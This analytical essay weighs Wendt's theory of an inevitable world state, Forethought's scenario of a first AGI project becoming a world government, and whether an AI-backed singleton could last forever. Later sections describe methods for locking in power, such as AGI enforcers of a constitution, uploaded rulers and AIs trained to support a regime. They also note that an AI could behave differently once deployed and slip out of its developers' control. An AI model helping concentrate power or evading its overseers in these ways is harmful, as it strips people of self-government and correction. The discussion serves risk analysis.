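Wendt's theory builds on an argument by the political scientist Daniel Deudney about destructive technology. Gunpowder and artillery helped strong states in late medieval Europe take over weaker ones, and the survivors were large enough to protect their people for several centuries. Ballistic missiles can now cross any border, and nuclear weapons can destroy a state in a single attack. Deudney compares older states to billiard balls and nuclear-age states to eggs. As weapons become more destructive, fighting between equals does more harm, and they have more reason to organise their security together. Attempts to build collective security after the wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945 suggest that leaders feel this pressure.

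Deudney claims only that global integration is probable. He treats new weapons as coming from outside the system of states, so nothing guarantees that they will keep appearing. Wendt replies that anarchy itself produces them. With no higher authority to rely on for protection, a frightened state arms itself, which frightens its neighbours into arming too. A state with better weapons may win a war, so the others have to copy it or risk destruction. Weapons therefore tend to become more destructive under anarchy, and the efficient size of a state keeps growing.

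Wendt thinks this still does not make a world state inevitable. He takes one reason from the philosopher Gregory Kavka. In Hobbes's state of nature, even a weak person can kill a strong one and survive, so everyone is desperate for protection. But a state that attacks a nuclear power cannot expect to survive the retaliation. As long as leaders are not suicidal, mutual deterrence makes life without a common ruler tolerable, and states may prefer a stand-off to giving up their sovereignty, as the United States and the Soviet Union did throughout the Cold War.

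The other reason is that Hobbes explained why people should obey an existing state, not how they could create one. Everyone might be better off under a common power, but the commitment problem makes one hard to create. Even if people agreed to create one, its soldiers and police would be armed and dangerous to each other, with no higher power to restrain them. Wendt concludes that self-interested states would never form a world state unless they changed what they care about.

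### The wish for recognition

Wendt finds the missing motive in Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition. To recognise someone is to accept that they have a legitimate standing of their own, which limits what you may do to them and obliges you to give reasons if you break those limits. A slave or an enemy without rights is not recognised in this way. Wendt thinks people want recognition about as much as they want physical security, and cites their willingness to die in wars and revolutions as evidence. He distinguishes being accepted as an independent person under the law from being respected for something special, such as great-power status. A world state would have to guarantee legal acceptance, but people could still compete peacefully for special respect.

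People often want recognition without having to give it, but Wendt argues that such one-sided arrangements do not last. Holding people down takes a lot of resources, and a master gets little from the respect of a slave whose opinion he considers worthless. He values recognition only from people he recognises in return, and people who recognise each other begin to think of themselves as "we". European states accepted each other's sovereignty in 1648 for selfish reasons, but this made them a group with common rules and some willingness to defend them against outsiders.

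Individuals want recognition from foreigners as well as from their compatriots. Under anarchy, each state keeps the right to decide that some outsiders do not count and may be killed, so nobody's standing is secure everywhere. Wendt argues that a permanent solution would require a state that recognises everyone equally and has the power to enforce their equal standing.

### Wendt's five stages

Wendt describes five ways for the world to be organised. The first four are unstable because each leaves people's wish for recognition partly unmet. He presents the five in order, from seemingly easiest to hardest to reach, but allows that the world could skip a stage or slip back.

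1. **A system of states.** States regard each other as enemies with no rights. A much stronger state conquers a weaker one, but its victims will eventually try to break away unless it comes to recognise them. Evenly matched states exhaust each other until mutual recognition looks better than another round of fighting. This stage ends because it gives nobody any recognition at all, and the costs of fighting keep rising.
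2. **A society of states.** States respect each other's right to exist but may still fight limited wars, for example over territory. These wars become more expensive as weapons improve. Citizens also become less willing to die in them once the survival of their state is no longer at stake. Their pressure teaches leaders to avoid war.
3. **A world society.** States settle their disputes peacefully and recognise each other's citizens. But nobody has to help the victim of an attack, and a revolution might bring an aggressive government to power anywhere. Suppose that A and B are at peace, and C threatens only B. If C conquers B, A will have a hostile neighbour where it used to have a friendly one. A therefore has its own reasons to defend B, and the two are likely to form a permanent alliance.
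4. **Collective security.** Every state treats an attack on one as an attack on all. But each remains sovereign, so it can leave the system and rearm, or decide one day that some group of foreigners no longer counts. People's standing still depends on the goodwill of states that are free to change their minds.
5. **The world state.** States and individuals give up the right to use organised violence on their own authority. A common power enforces everyone's standing.

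The history Carneiro tells gives some support to Wendt's account of conquest. Around 1560, one of the subject peoples of Coosa, a chiefdom in what is now the state of Georgia, stopped paying tribute and broke away. But Powhatan, who ruled 163 villages in Virginia when the English arrived, made his chiefdom more secure by replacing conquered chiefs with his brothers and sons, which had little to do with recognising the conquered. A future ruler with loyal machines might manage without recognition for much longer.

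Wendt gives three reasons why collective security would lead to a world state and not back to an earlier stage. First, memories of the world wars helped to unite Europe, and a shared memory of something like a regional nuclear war might do the same for the world. Second, states that already defend each other would find it awkward to explain why they refuse to make that duty binding. Third, and most important to him, recognition that nobody can enforce is not really recognition, so people would keep struggling for recognition that can be enforced.

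He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years of 2003, but adds a question mark and says that his argument does not depend on the date. He cites Carneiro's counts only as evidence of the direction of change, not as the basis for this guess.

### Why great powers might join

Wendt considers great powers the biggest obstacle to a world state. Small states have little to lose from equal treatment under law, but a country like the United States can usually protect itself and treat others as it likes. Wendt expects this freedom to become less valuable. He argues that as destructive weapons spread, small states such as North Korea and even private groups such as al-Qaeda will be able to threaten the strongest countries. Small and middle powers may also unite into new great powers, which could set off arms races. He thinks a rational great power would eventually accept binding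 law to stop making enemies.

The cases Wendt chose have not gone the way he predicted so far. North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006, and the United States responded with sanctions, missile defences and, later, summits. It fought al-Qaeda with invasions, drone strikes and mass surveillance. It did not agree to share sovereignty in response to either threat, and repression seems at least as natural a response to threats from the weak as recognition does. Wendt could reply that twenty years is too short a time to test his argument.

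Wendt's argument also requires that dangerous technology spreads. If AI gave one country an overwhelming lead, that country would not need other countries' consent, and the result might be conquest rather than Wendt's world of equals.

### Shannon's objection

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt’s Violation of the Constructivist Project*, objects that Wendt's theory takes away people's power to choose. In Wendt's earlier work, well known for the slogan "anarchy is what states make of it", people choose among different ideas of who they are, and their interests depend on what they choose. Shannon finds it paradoxical to add that all these choices must lead to the same result. If people can really choose, some of their conflicts might never be resolved.

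Wendt replied in the same issue of the journal that people's choices start and sustain the process, but that the system as a whole develops in a direction nobody has to intend. He expects rational people to adjust to the new structure as it takes shape. His original article stresses that there are many routes to a world state and that people remain responsible for how much suffering occurs along the way. He adds that a world state, by ending war, would let people do things together that they can't do under anarchy.

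Shannon's objection fails if it is only that free choices are unpredictable. Nobody forces Germans to marry, yet statisticians can forecast fairly well how many will marry next year. The objection is stronger if it means that people could resist a world state. Wendt says that people who believe a world state is coming could redefine their interests and bring it about sooner. By the same reasoning, people who dread it could delay it, perhaps by keeping their borders closed, refusing binding treaties and teaching their children to value independence. Wendt needs to show that they could not delay it indefinitely. The desire for recognition may even strengthen their resistance, since many people want the world to recognise their nation as sovereign.

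### History with a destination

Wendt's theory is teleological, meaning that it explains events partly by the end they lead to. Most scientists have avoided such explanations since the seventeenth century, except where someone intends the result. Wendt argues that they also make sense without intention. A puppy does not try to become a dog, but it will become one unless illness or death prevents it, and he thinks an account of its growth would be incomplete without the adult dog.

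He thinks anarchy guides world politics much as DNA guides a puppy's growth by limiting what its cells can do. Anarchy selects some kinds of behaviour and punishes others. When disorder threatens the system, people add new rules, which create new problems, until they reach an arrangement that sustains itself. He borrows the term "attractor" from theories of self-organisation for a state that a system moves toward and then settles in. He does not claim that the future acts on the past.

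One weakness of the puppy comparison is that biologists know what puppies become because they have watched many grow up, whereas there is only one world system and it is still developing. Wendt calls this "a hard epistemological problem". He also admits that a system's attractor can be a repeating cycle. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* reports a pattern of rise and decline that would fit a cycle quite well, although its occasional jumps to greater size would also fit Wendt's prediction of a world state. Wendt argues that a world state based on equal recognition would have no internal cause of collapse, but that does not show that anyone will create one.

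It is also unclear how much the teleology adds. Arms races, war-weariness and the wish for recognition are ordinary causes, and a historian could trace their effects without mentioning an end point. Whether a world state is inevitable depends on whether these causes are strong enough to overcome every obstacle, and calling it the end point of the process does not make it any more likely.

### Must recognition be enforceable?

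Wendt's argument that collective security will lead to a world state depends on the idea that people cannot feel truly recognised while others remain free to withdraw that recognition. But in ordinary life they often can. Friends, for example, value each other's respect although no court can enforce it, and might value it less if one could. Wendt also says that recognition has to be freely given. He can reconcile this with a world state by saying that states would freely agree to a law that later binds them, as couples do when they marry. But this shows only that binding recognition is possible, not that people will insist on it.

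Norwegians voted against joining the European Communities in 1972 and the European Union in 1994. They had no common government to appeal to if Sweden stopped respecting their independence, but they evidently felt secure enough. Canada is a harder case for Wendt's critics. Canadians lived peacefully beside a much stronger neighbour for over a century, until Donald Trump, soon after winning the 2024 election, began talking about making their country the 51st state. This showed how quickly goodwill can change after an election, as Wendt would expect. But when American recognition of their independence became less secure, Canadians wanted more distance from the United States rather than a common authority with it. Many avoided American goods, and their government looked for closer ties elsewhere.

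States may also have a good reason to keep their recognition of each other voluntary, although Wendt suggests that their only reason would be to stay free to change their minds. A state could be sincerely committed to everyone's rights and still fear what an enforcer stronger than any country might do. Wendt answers that a world state built on equal recognition is unlikely to be despotic, but states would have to believe this before they signed, when they could not yet know what kind of world state they would get.

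### What could count against the theory

Wendt proposes three kinds of evidence: the long consolidation of political units, the histories of existing states, and computer simulations of how states interact. He accepts that none would be decisive. His treatment of setbacks is more worrying, because he says any step backward will eventually be followed by two steps forward. He argues that if the Axis powers had conquered the world, either their victims would have revolted and restored anarchy, or the conquerors would have recognised them and created a world state. Decolonisation roughly quadrupled the number of states, but Wendt counts it as support for his theory, because people who have won recognition for their own nation may later be willing to join something larger.

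Each of these explanations is reasonable. The empires of 1945 denied most of their subjects equal standing, and a union of free countries probably would be more stable than an empire. But if both union and break-up support the theory, and there is no deadline, it is hard to see what observation would refute it. When oppressed people do not rebel, Wendt can say that they have learned not to expect recognition, or that rebellion is too hard to organise, so the theory could be consistent with even a thousand years of anarchy.

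Wendt's argument can still be partly tested against the regions he considered most advanced. In 2003 he wrote that the European Union was "not far" from meeting his requirements for a state within its own region. Since then the union has admitted more members, but Britain left in 2020, and the remaining governments still command their own armies. NATO, the best example of collective security, has kept much the same form since 1949 without becoming a state, which is odd if collective security is as unstable as Wendt thinks. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 supports his view that a world of sovereign states cannot control a violent great power, but not his view that such states are gradually learning to avoid war.

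Later scholars have mostly asked less ambitious questions. *Introduction* (Albert, Harste and colleagues, 2012), which opens a collection of articles on world state futures, asks whether parts of a world state already exist, whether one is in some sense inevitable, and under what conditions it could last. If courts, trade bodies and peacekeeping missions count as parts, then parts of a world state may well exist already. But a world with many such bodies and several independent armies would not meet Wendt's definition, and he is right not to loosen that definition to make his forecast come true.

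History could refute Wendt's theory if a war ended civilisation before a world state formed. If each year of anarchy carried a 0.5% chance of such a war, the chance of surviving the next 150 years would be about 47%. Wendt does not discuss this possibility, though he could call such a war an interruption from outside, like a disease that kills a puppy before it grows up. But by his own account anarchy drives states to build ever more destructive weapons, so the process that is supposed to lead to a world state could also prevent one.

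## Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Wendt's world state would take generations to form, and the great powers would have to agree to it. Forethought, a research group, describes a much quicker route in which the first project to build AGI ends up governing the world, perhaps without anyone having planned it. Forethought reasons as follows:

1. People learn to build AGI that reliably follows the instructions its makers give it.
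2. The makers must decide who has the last word when those instructions are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own board, which would then control the AGI and any later systems the project builds.
3. An intelligence explosion quickly turns AGI into superintelligence.
4. Unless others act fast, the project's lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage.
5. For a time, the project alone determines what happens to the world. It could give power back, for example by publishing its models or handing them to political leaders, but nobody could make it do so.

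A project with a decisive strategic advantage might automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm every other military without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Patell and Guest define the term more strictly than Forethought does, because they also require that the holder be able to keep its position indefinitely. A project that could dominate the world for three years before losing its lead would meet Forethought's definition but not Patell and Guest's.

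According to Forethought, whether the first AGI project could become a world government depends on the speed, duration and concentration of the intelligence explosion. Greater speed turns a short lead into a larger advantage. If AI research became ten times faster, four months of it would produce more than three years of progress at the old rate. Duration determines how far ahead the project gets before returns diminish. Concentration means how little the project depends on outsiders, since a project that still needs foreign chips or factories has to bargain for them. Forethought says current evidence can't rule out a fast, long and concentrated explosion, but it does not predict one.

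The first claim is a serious assumption. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that developers can reward an AI system for what it does without knowing why it does it, so it may behave differently once it is in use. If the project lost control of a superintelligence, the AI might end up in charge, which would make the board's constitution irrelevant.

### Outgrowing the rest of the world

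A country could gain overwhelming power through economic growth alone. Suppose it starts with 15% of world output, about the share Assadi gives for China or the United States, and grows 30% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. It would produce 95% of world output after about 20 years. To get there, the ratio of its output to everyone else's would have to rise about 108-fold, from 15 to 85 (about 0.18) to 95 to 5 (19). The ratio would rise by a factor of 1.30 ÷ 1.03, or about 1.26, each year.

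| Leader's annual growth | Everyone else's annual growth | Years from 15% to 50% | Years from 15% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3% | 7 | 20 |
| 100% (doubling) | 3% | 3 | 7 |
| 30% | 15% | 14 | 38 |
| 30% | 30% | Never | Never |

Even 30% is about three times China's growth rate in its best decades. The last two rows show how much the result depends on other countries failing to keep up. Assadi notes that several countries might accelerate at nearly the same time, which would leave the balance of power largely unchanged.

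Assadi's comparison with Britain's industrial revolution makes the argument look somewhat stronger than it is. When Britain went from about 1% to about 15% of world output, its output rose about 17-fold relative to everyone else's. The same relative rise would take a country from 15% to about 75%, and reaching 95% from 15% would take a relative rise six times as large. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) puts the increase in Britain's share at eightfold, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States from about 25% to about 70%. Economic figures for that period are rough, but both estimates suggest that a repeat of the industrial revolution could make one country dominant but not unchallenged.

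AGI might change this by making growth accelerate. Today it takes decades to raise a larger population of workers, but an economy run by AI could use its output to build more workers, which would produce more output to build still more. A bigger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. In the simplest version of this model, each country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest with 40%, then by the time the leader's output has grown a hundredfold, everyone else's has about tripled, and the leader has 98% of the total.

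If the United States has 25% of world output and other countries trade freely with each other, their combined economy is three times as large and would outgrow the American one. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow the rest of the world. The United States and its allies already have more than half, so a bloc could do this more easily than a single country.

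According to the essay, the spread of technology is a more convincing objection. Copying something is easier than discovering it, which is partly why Japan and China grew so fast in the twentieth century. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model made similar systems much easier to build, even though the company kept the model secret. The leader's own companies would also want to sell AI services abroad. If an American AI taught German workers to build better robots in German factories, both the robots and the factories for the next generation would be in Germany. The essay tentatively concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology at home.

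### How large AI leads have been

So far, no AI developer has stayed far ahead for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the research group Epoch AI's index of AI capability, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year after its release in March 2023. No model since has led for much more than three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the typical model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures count models, so some of the changes were companies overtaking their own products.

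Models that anyone can download are also fairly close behind. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was about 8 points on the index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag can be longer on particular skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of whether AI can follow furniture assembly.

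The gap between countries matters more for world government than the gap between companies. Epoch's scores suggest that the gap between countries is around half a year. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, released in May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the previous November. In September, a separate ranking by Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third. All three are American, so the United States had a modest lead over other countries, but no American company was far ahead of the others.

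With leads this short, growth would have to be extraordinary to make one country dominant. If the country in the earlier example, with 15% of world output, started doubling its economy every year and everyone else started doing the same four months later, its share would rise only to about 18%. To reach 95% within those four months, it would have to double its output about every 18 days. Forethought thinks an economy near the limits of technology might double in a few weeks, but nobody expects a country to reach those limits within four months of building AGI.

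This is only partly reassuring. The rankings cover only models that outsiders can test, and a company whose AI was rapidly improving itself might keep its best systems private. Past leads also date from a period when people still did most of the research. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI (2025)* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who argues that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because it could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones.

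*Against racing to AGI* replies that the leader's advantage depends on what its rivals have. A very advanced AI might easily defeat a country that had only today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over a country whose AI was one step behind. Aschenbrenner would be right only if each step were very large or the follower stopped advancing.

### Whether AI research is feeding on itself

An intelligence explosion needs AI to improve AI fast enough to overcome the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) works out how strong this feedback must be. In the paper's model, a 1% improvement in algorithms directly changes how easy further improvements are to find, and it also makes AI systems better at finding them. If the two effects together raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%, progress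 accelerates even without more researchers or computing power.

Suppose the direct effect is 0.4%. Suppose also that 1% better algorithms make AI 0.8% more capable, and that each 1% gain in capability speeds up discovery by 0.5%. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.8%. Progress would continue, but its growth rate would fall unless people kept adding researchers and chips. If each 1% gain in capability sped up discovery by 1% instead, the total would be 1.2% and progress would accelerate.

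On current data, the model predicts a sustained acceleration only if each additional point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough", though they think it has been strengthening. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

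Even if the feedback became strong enough, it might not last, because AI systems could run short of chips for experiments, good training data or human judgement about which experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish broad ability from a narrow talent for improving algorithms. An AI could become excellent at AI research without getting much better at running factories or winning wars. A project with such a system would be far ahead on the index without being close to controlling the world.

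### What could stop a project in the lead

Nuclear weapons can make economic size much less important. Assadi observes that North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and its ability to bombard Seoul give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. A coalition with 5% of world output might similarly hold out against one with 95%. But if one country learned to block nuclear missiles reliably, it might be able to conquer the others without first outgrowing them.

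Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to overcome nuclear deterrence, and others worry that AI could find hidden submarines or disable the systems that launch a retaliatory strike. Fearon doubts this. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, he argues that nuclear states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. It is hard to be confident in either view because nobody has built a superintelligence. But the leader would need to be very confident before attempting a disarming attack, since a few missed submarines could destroy several of its cities.

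Other countries could also threaten to cut off the supply of chips. Taiwan makes a large share of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. Forethought suggests that foreign governments might use such threats, or threats of war, to gain access to the leader's models. A cut-off would hurt a project that needed more chips to keep improving, but it would do much less harm to one that already had enough and was improving mainly through better algorithms, because its existing chips would keep working.

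A private company faces an additional obstacle in its own government. The United States, for example, could monitor an American AI company and take control of it if it became too powerful. Forethought therefore considers a company the least likely kind of project to become a world government. But the government would have to notice the company's growing power in time, and might find it difficult to confront a company whose AI already ran many government offices.

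### Who should build AGI, on this argument

If the first AGI project may end up governing the world, it matters who runs it. Forethought recommends that a government rather than a company lead the project. A private AGI would by default obey the chief executive or whatever rules govern the company. The chief executive might outwit the board, win it over or ignore it once the AGI was working. Even if the rules held, power would belong to the largest shareholders. Governments have more right to political power and more experience of controlling it.

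Second, Forethought recommends that several governments share the project, so that the others can resist if one becomes authoritarian. Suppose that each democratic country has a 20% chance of having a leader who would try to turn the project into an autocracy. If the leaders of four such countries would have to cooperate to do this, and their intentions are independent, the chance that all four would try is 0.2<sup>4</sup>, or 0.16%.

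But authoritarian politics can spread between countries. Suppose there is a 10% chance of an international wave that makes each leader 80% likely to try, while in normal times each is about 13% likely. Each leader's overall chance of trying is still 20%, but the chance of all four trying rises to about 4%. The calculation also assumes that no leader could act alone. That might not be true if the United States had a majority of the votes, as in Forethought's Intelsat model.

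These first two recommendations would probably make a world government better if one arose, but they would also make one more likely. A government-led project has no stronger domestic authority above it, and a multilateral project could include the whole chip supply chain, leaving outsiders with little to withhold. If a company's project had a 5% chance of becoming a world government, and half of such governments would be autocratic, the risk of a global autocracy would be 2.5%. A multilateral project with a 40% chance of becoming a world government and a 10% chance of then being autocratic would carry a 4% risk. Nobody knows the real numbers, so either project could carry the greater risk.

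The third recommendation is that only democracies should govern the project. Forethought argues that the United States would never accept an equal vote for every person on Earth, and might go ahead alone if pressed to. It also argues that most of the gain in moral diversity comes from the first widening of control. Replacing one ruler with a hundred million voters multiplies the number of people represented far more than going from several hundred million voters to eight billion, which multiplies it by only about ten. But this counts people as if each had a separate moral outlook. The last tenfold increase would bring in most of the world's religions and cultures, which the early members might hardly represent.

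The most controversial argument for limiting the project to democracies uses a survey of 24 countries. Forethought reports that 64% of people said rule by the military or by a strong leader would be a good way to govern their country, compared with 31% in the eight countries most likely to join the project. The survey appears to be the one reported in Pew Research Center's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024), which gives a median of 31% for all 24 countries. National figures ranged from 8% in Sweden to 85% in India.

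Forethought's figure is probably higher because it weights countries by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so its 85% would count for much more than Sweden's 8%. Weighting by population is a reasonable way to guess how a global electorate might lean, but it makes the result depend heavily on one country, and the survey did not include China. Many people also approve of more than one system. Pew Research Center found majority support for representative democracy in every country, with a median of 77%. Someone who wants a strong leader at home also may not want a foreign leader to rule the world.

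Forethought also wants to fix each member's share of the votes in advance. With one vote per person, a country could gain power by creating huge numbers of digital citizens, or by raising children with artificial wombs and robot carers. If each country had one vote instead, people in about a hundred small countries would each have at least a hundred times the voting power of an American. Fixed shares would avoid both problems, but Forethought admits they would create another. If one member's population later grew tenfold while the others' stayed the same, each of its citizens would have a tenth of their former voting power.

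Forethought holds these views weakly, describes the note as work in progress, and would make the governing terms explicitly temporary. It says that the possibility of a world government makes each feature more desirable, not that any feature is desirable overall. Government control might concentrate power further, since companies face more checks than governments do, and governments might be worse at keeping AI safe.

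### How excluded countries might see it

The last recommendation is that outsiders receive major benefits from AGI and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Without these, they might steal the project's models, bomb its data centres, or take risks with safety to catch up.

The project could promise other countries benefits more easily than security. It could give every country cheap medicines and a share of its income, but it could withdraw them later. Outsiders would therefore want guarantees while they still had some bargaining power, perhaps a veto over military uses of the AGI or shared physical control of the computers. But Forethought is reluctant to give authoritarian governments much formal power. China, the outsider most able to retaliate, might reasonably conclude that it should act before the project succeeds.

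Democracies outside the project would have a different complaint, because it might look to them like a club of rich allies. The argument that global democracy is too risky would also sound to them much like the old arguments for empire. The eight countries that Forethought considers most likely to join are the United States, Canada, Britain, Australia, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea, which together have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought picks them because they lead in AI, are close allies of the United States or make essential parts of the chip supply chain. India, Brazil and Indonesia also elect their governments, but they are not on the list.

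## Is a single highest decision-maker a stable state?

India or Brazil might put up with a few decades of dominance by a foreign AI project if they expected its power to fade, as the power of earlier empires did. Some writers on AI doubt that it would fade. They think a singleton with advanced technology could remove the things that have always brought rulers down, and so last as long as civilisation does. Whether they are right depends on what AI can do and on what counts as a stable political order.

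### Meanings of stability

A stable fixed point is a condition that a system returns to after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. A large enough disturbance can still push the system out of that condition. A cycle is a repeating series of conditions, none of which lasts. If conquerors united the world every few thousand years and their empires always fell apart, the pattern would be stable even though no empire was. An absorbing state, such as human extinction, is one that a system can enter but never leave.

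Wendt argues only that a world state would be a fixed point. He considers whether anarchy and world states might keep replacing each other, but sees nothing inside a world state that would necessarily bring it down. He accepts that an outside shock could break it up. People who expect AI to make a singleton permanent are making a stronger claim, much closer to saying that it would be an absorbing state, which cannot be left once entered.

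*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in more loosely, as a sharp drop in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. By that definition, an American or Chinese victory in a race to superintelligence could lock something in even if the winner's government later changed beyond recognition.

These differences matter over very long periods. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would have ruled for only a tiny fraction of the time Earth will support life. If that time is 500 million years, a government would need a risk of collapse below about one in seven million per century to have an even chance of lasting that long.

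### Uniting once or many times

The usual argument for expecting a permanent singleton is that it has to form only once. The world can unite and break apart any number of times, but if any one of those unions can stop every rival and revolt, it will be permanent.

A simple model shows how much depends on durability. Suppose that a divided world has a 5% chance of uniting in any century, and that a united world has some fixed chance of breaking up. Over a very long time, unions must break up about as often as they form. If *a* is the chance of forming, *b* the chance of breaking up and *u* the share of time that the world is united, then *u* × *b* = (1 − *u*) × *a*, so

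*u* = *a*/(*a* + *b*).

| Chance of breaking up, per century | Average life of a union | Share of time united |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,000 years | 50% |
| 0.5% | 20,000 years | 91% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 years | 98% |

If a divided world is as likely to unite in any given period as a united world is to split, the world alternates between the two and is united half the time on average. If unions last fifty times as long, that share rises to 98%, although every union still ends.

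If unions never broke up, the world would eventually unite for good, but this could take a long time. With a 5% chance of uniting each century, the chance that the world is still divided is about 49% after 1,400 years and 5% after 5,900 years.

Humanity might go extinct before a permanent singleton forms. If a divided world has a 5% chance of becoming a permanent singleton each century and a 1% chance of extinction, the probability that the singleton comes first is 5/(5 + 1), or about 83%.

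The argument holds even if some unions are temporary. Suppose only one in ten is permanent, and the other nine eventually break up and leave the world divided again. Each century of division brings a 0.5% chance of a permanent singleton and a 1% chance of extinction. If humanity doesn't go extinct during the temporary unions, a permanent singleton comes before extinction with probability 0.5/1.5, or about 33%. That is four times the probability for a world that could unite only once.

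A very durable singleton can still lead to a different outcome from a permanent one. If each union has a 0.1% chance per century of breaking up, and prevents extinction while it lasts, the world will go through an average of five unions, each lasting 100,000 years on average, before dying out during a divided period.

### A world that stays divided

These figures assume that the chance of unification stays the same while the world is divided. If it falls quickly enough, the world may never unite. Suppose the chance is 5% in the first century and then halves every century. The chances add up to 10%, so the probability that a singleton ever forms is just under 10%.

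If the chance falls more slowly, to a half of 5% in the second century, a third of 5% in the third and so on, the sum of the chances grows without limit and a singleton will eventually form, but the odds would take about 57 million years to become even. Unification is certain only if the chances, added up over all future centuries or years, have no upper limit.

Space settlement might lower the chance of a single highest decision-maker. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill, suggests that star systems may be much easier to defend than to attack. Whoever first occupied them, or bought them at auction, could hold them indefinitely. The essay estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, so this division of space could begin soon after an intelligence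 explosion. If several powers took part, civilisation might remain divided for good.

AI might also preserve a division on Earth. Two countries could build all their military and police machines to obey the same treaty, and check each other's machines. If the treaty guaranteed both countries' independence, it might keep the world divided as reliably as a constitution could keep it united. Assadi adds that competition could settle into a lasting equilibrium if technology stopped advancing, because no new inventions would change which practices win.

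A permanently divided world would be another absorbing state. If it had a 4% chance of arriving each century, alongside 5% for a permanent singleton and 1% for extinction, the singleton would come first only half the time. So the asymmetry argument depends on unity becoming permanent more easily than division. This might be true because independent powers have to keep each other in check forever, while a singleton faces threats only from within.

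### How AI could keep a ruler in power

Death has greatly limited rulers' control over the future. Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered everyone to attend Catholic Mass. A few years later, her half-sister and successor Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass and penalised people who did not attend Anglican services.

Bostrom suggested in 2005 that surveillance, mind control and other security technologies might let a singleton prevent any challenge from within. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman describe a more specific method, which Forethought summarises. A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution forever could:

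1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, for example by making every military and police robot obey it.
3. Store copies of the AGI in many places, so that no single disaster could destroy them all.
4. Reload the original from time to time, to check whether the AGIs now in charge still have the goals they started with.

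Forethought compares the last step to asking James Madison and Alexander Hamilton in person what the US Constitution means. Assadi similarly argues that an AGI need not age or die, that error correction could keep its goals intact where a written text might be lost or misread, and that people could reset it to an earlier state if its goals drifted.

The rulers might not die either. Forethought imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. A ruler could also design the next generation. If most of the population were AIs with preferences chosen by their makers, these AIs might sincerely support the regime, which would hardly need to spy on them. And once scientists had discovered nearly everything, new technology would no longer upset the established order.

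This is all speculative. Holden Karnofsky argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* he calls his main discussion of the idea "pretty hand-wavy". He relied partly on informal notes by Riedel, who later co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*. That paper makes the case more carefully, but it still concerns machines that nobody has built. Forethought estimates that this century's events will remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-run future could be, which would still leave most of it open.

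A ruler wouldn't need all of this technology at the start. Forethought uses the term "lock-in escape velocity" to describe a government that is very likely to hold power for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses the twenty to secure another forty.

The method works only if the risk of losing power falls fast enough from one period to the next. If the risk is 10% in the first period and halves in each later one, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. If the risk instead stays at 10% per period, the average risk per year still keeps halving, since each period is twice as long as the one before. But the government then has only a 35% chance of surviving the first ten periods, which together last about 10,000 years, and it is certain to fall eventually.

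### Drift, factions and distance

Learning is a problem for any plan to keep an AI's goals fixed. An AGI that runs a civilisation for a million years will face questions its makers never imagined, and if it learns from experience, its goals may change along with its beliefs. A stored copy of the original AGI would not change, but it would know nothing of what had happened since, so it may be a poor judge of whether its successor is still faithful to the original goals. Madison could not say how the Constitution applies to mobile phones until somebody explained phones to him, and the explanation might influence his answer. Similarly, the successor being judged might be the one explaining events to the original. Giving rival explanations to several copies of the original would help, but someone would have to choose the explainers.

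In a comment on *The Choice Transition*, Elias Schmied suggests that learning may always involve trying variations and keeping what works. If so, a civilisation that wanted to get better at anything would have to allow some competition, and the winners might be whatever is best at gaining power. To stay in control forever, its rulers would have to manage every kind of competition, including competition among ideas in their own deliberations. Schmied thinks this would be hard but not necessarily impossible.

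Factions could also form at the top. A Politburo made up of copies of Stalin might be less stable than the real one, because each member would share his ambition and his distrust of colleagues. The copies would begin to differ as soon as they had different experiences. Forethought notes that digital people might edit their own minds to make their loyalty to a party or a faith unshakeable. This could hold a ruling group together if everyone chose the same loyalty, but if the group split between two loyalties, neither side could persuade the other.

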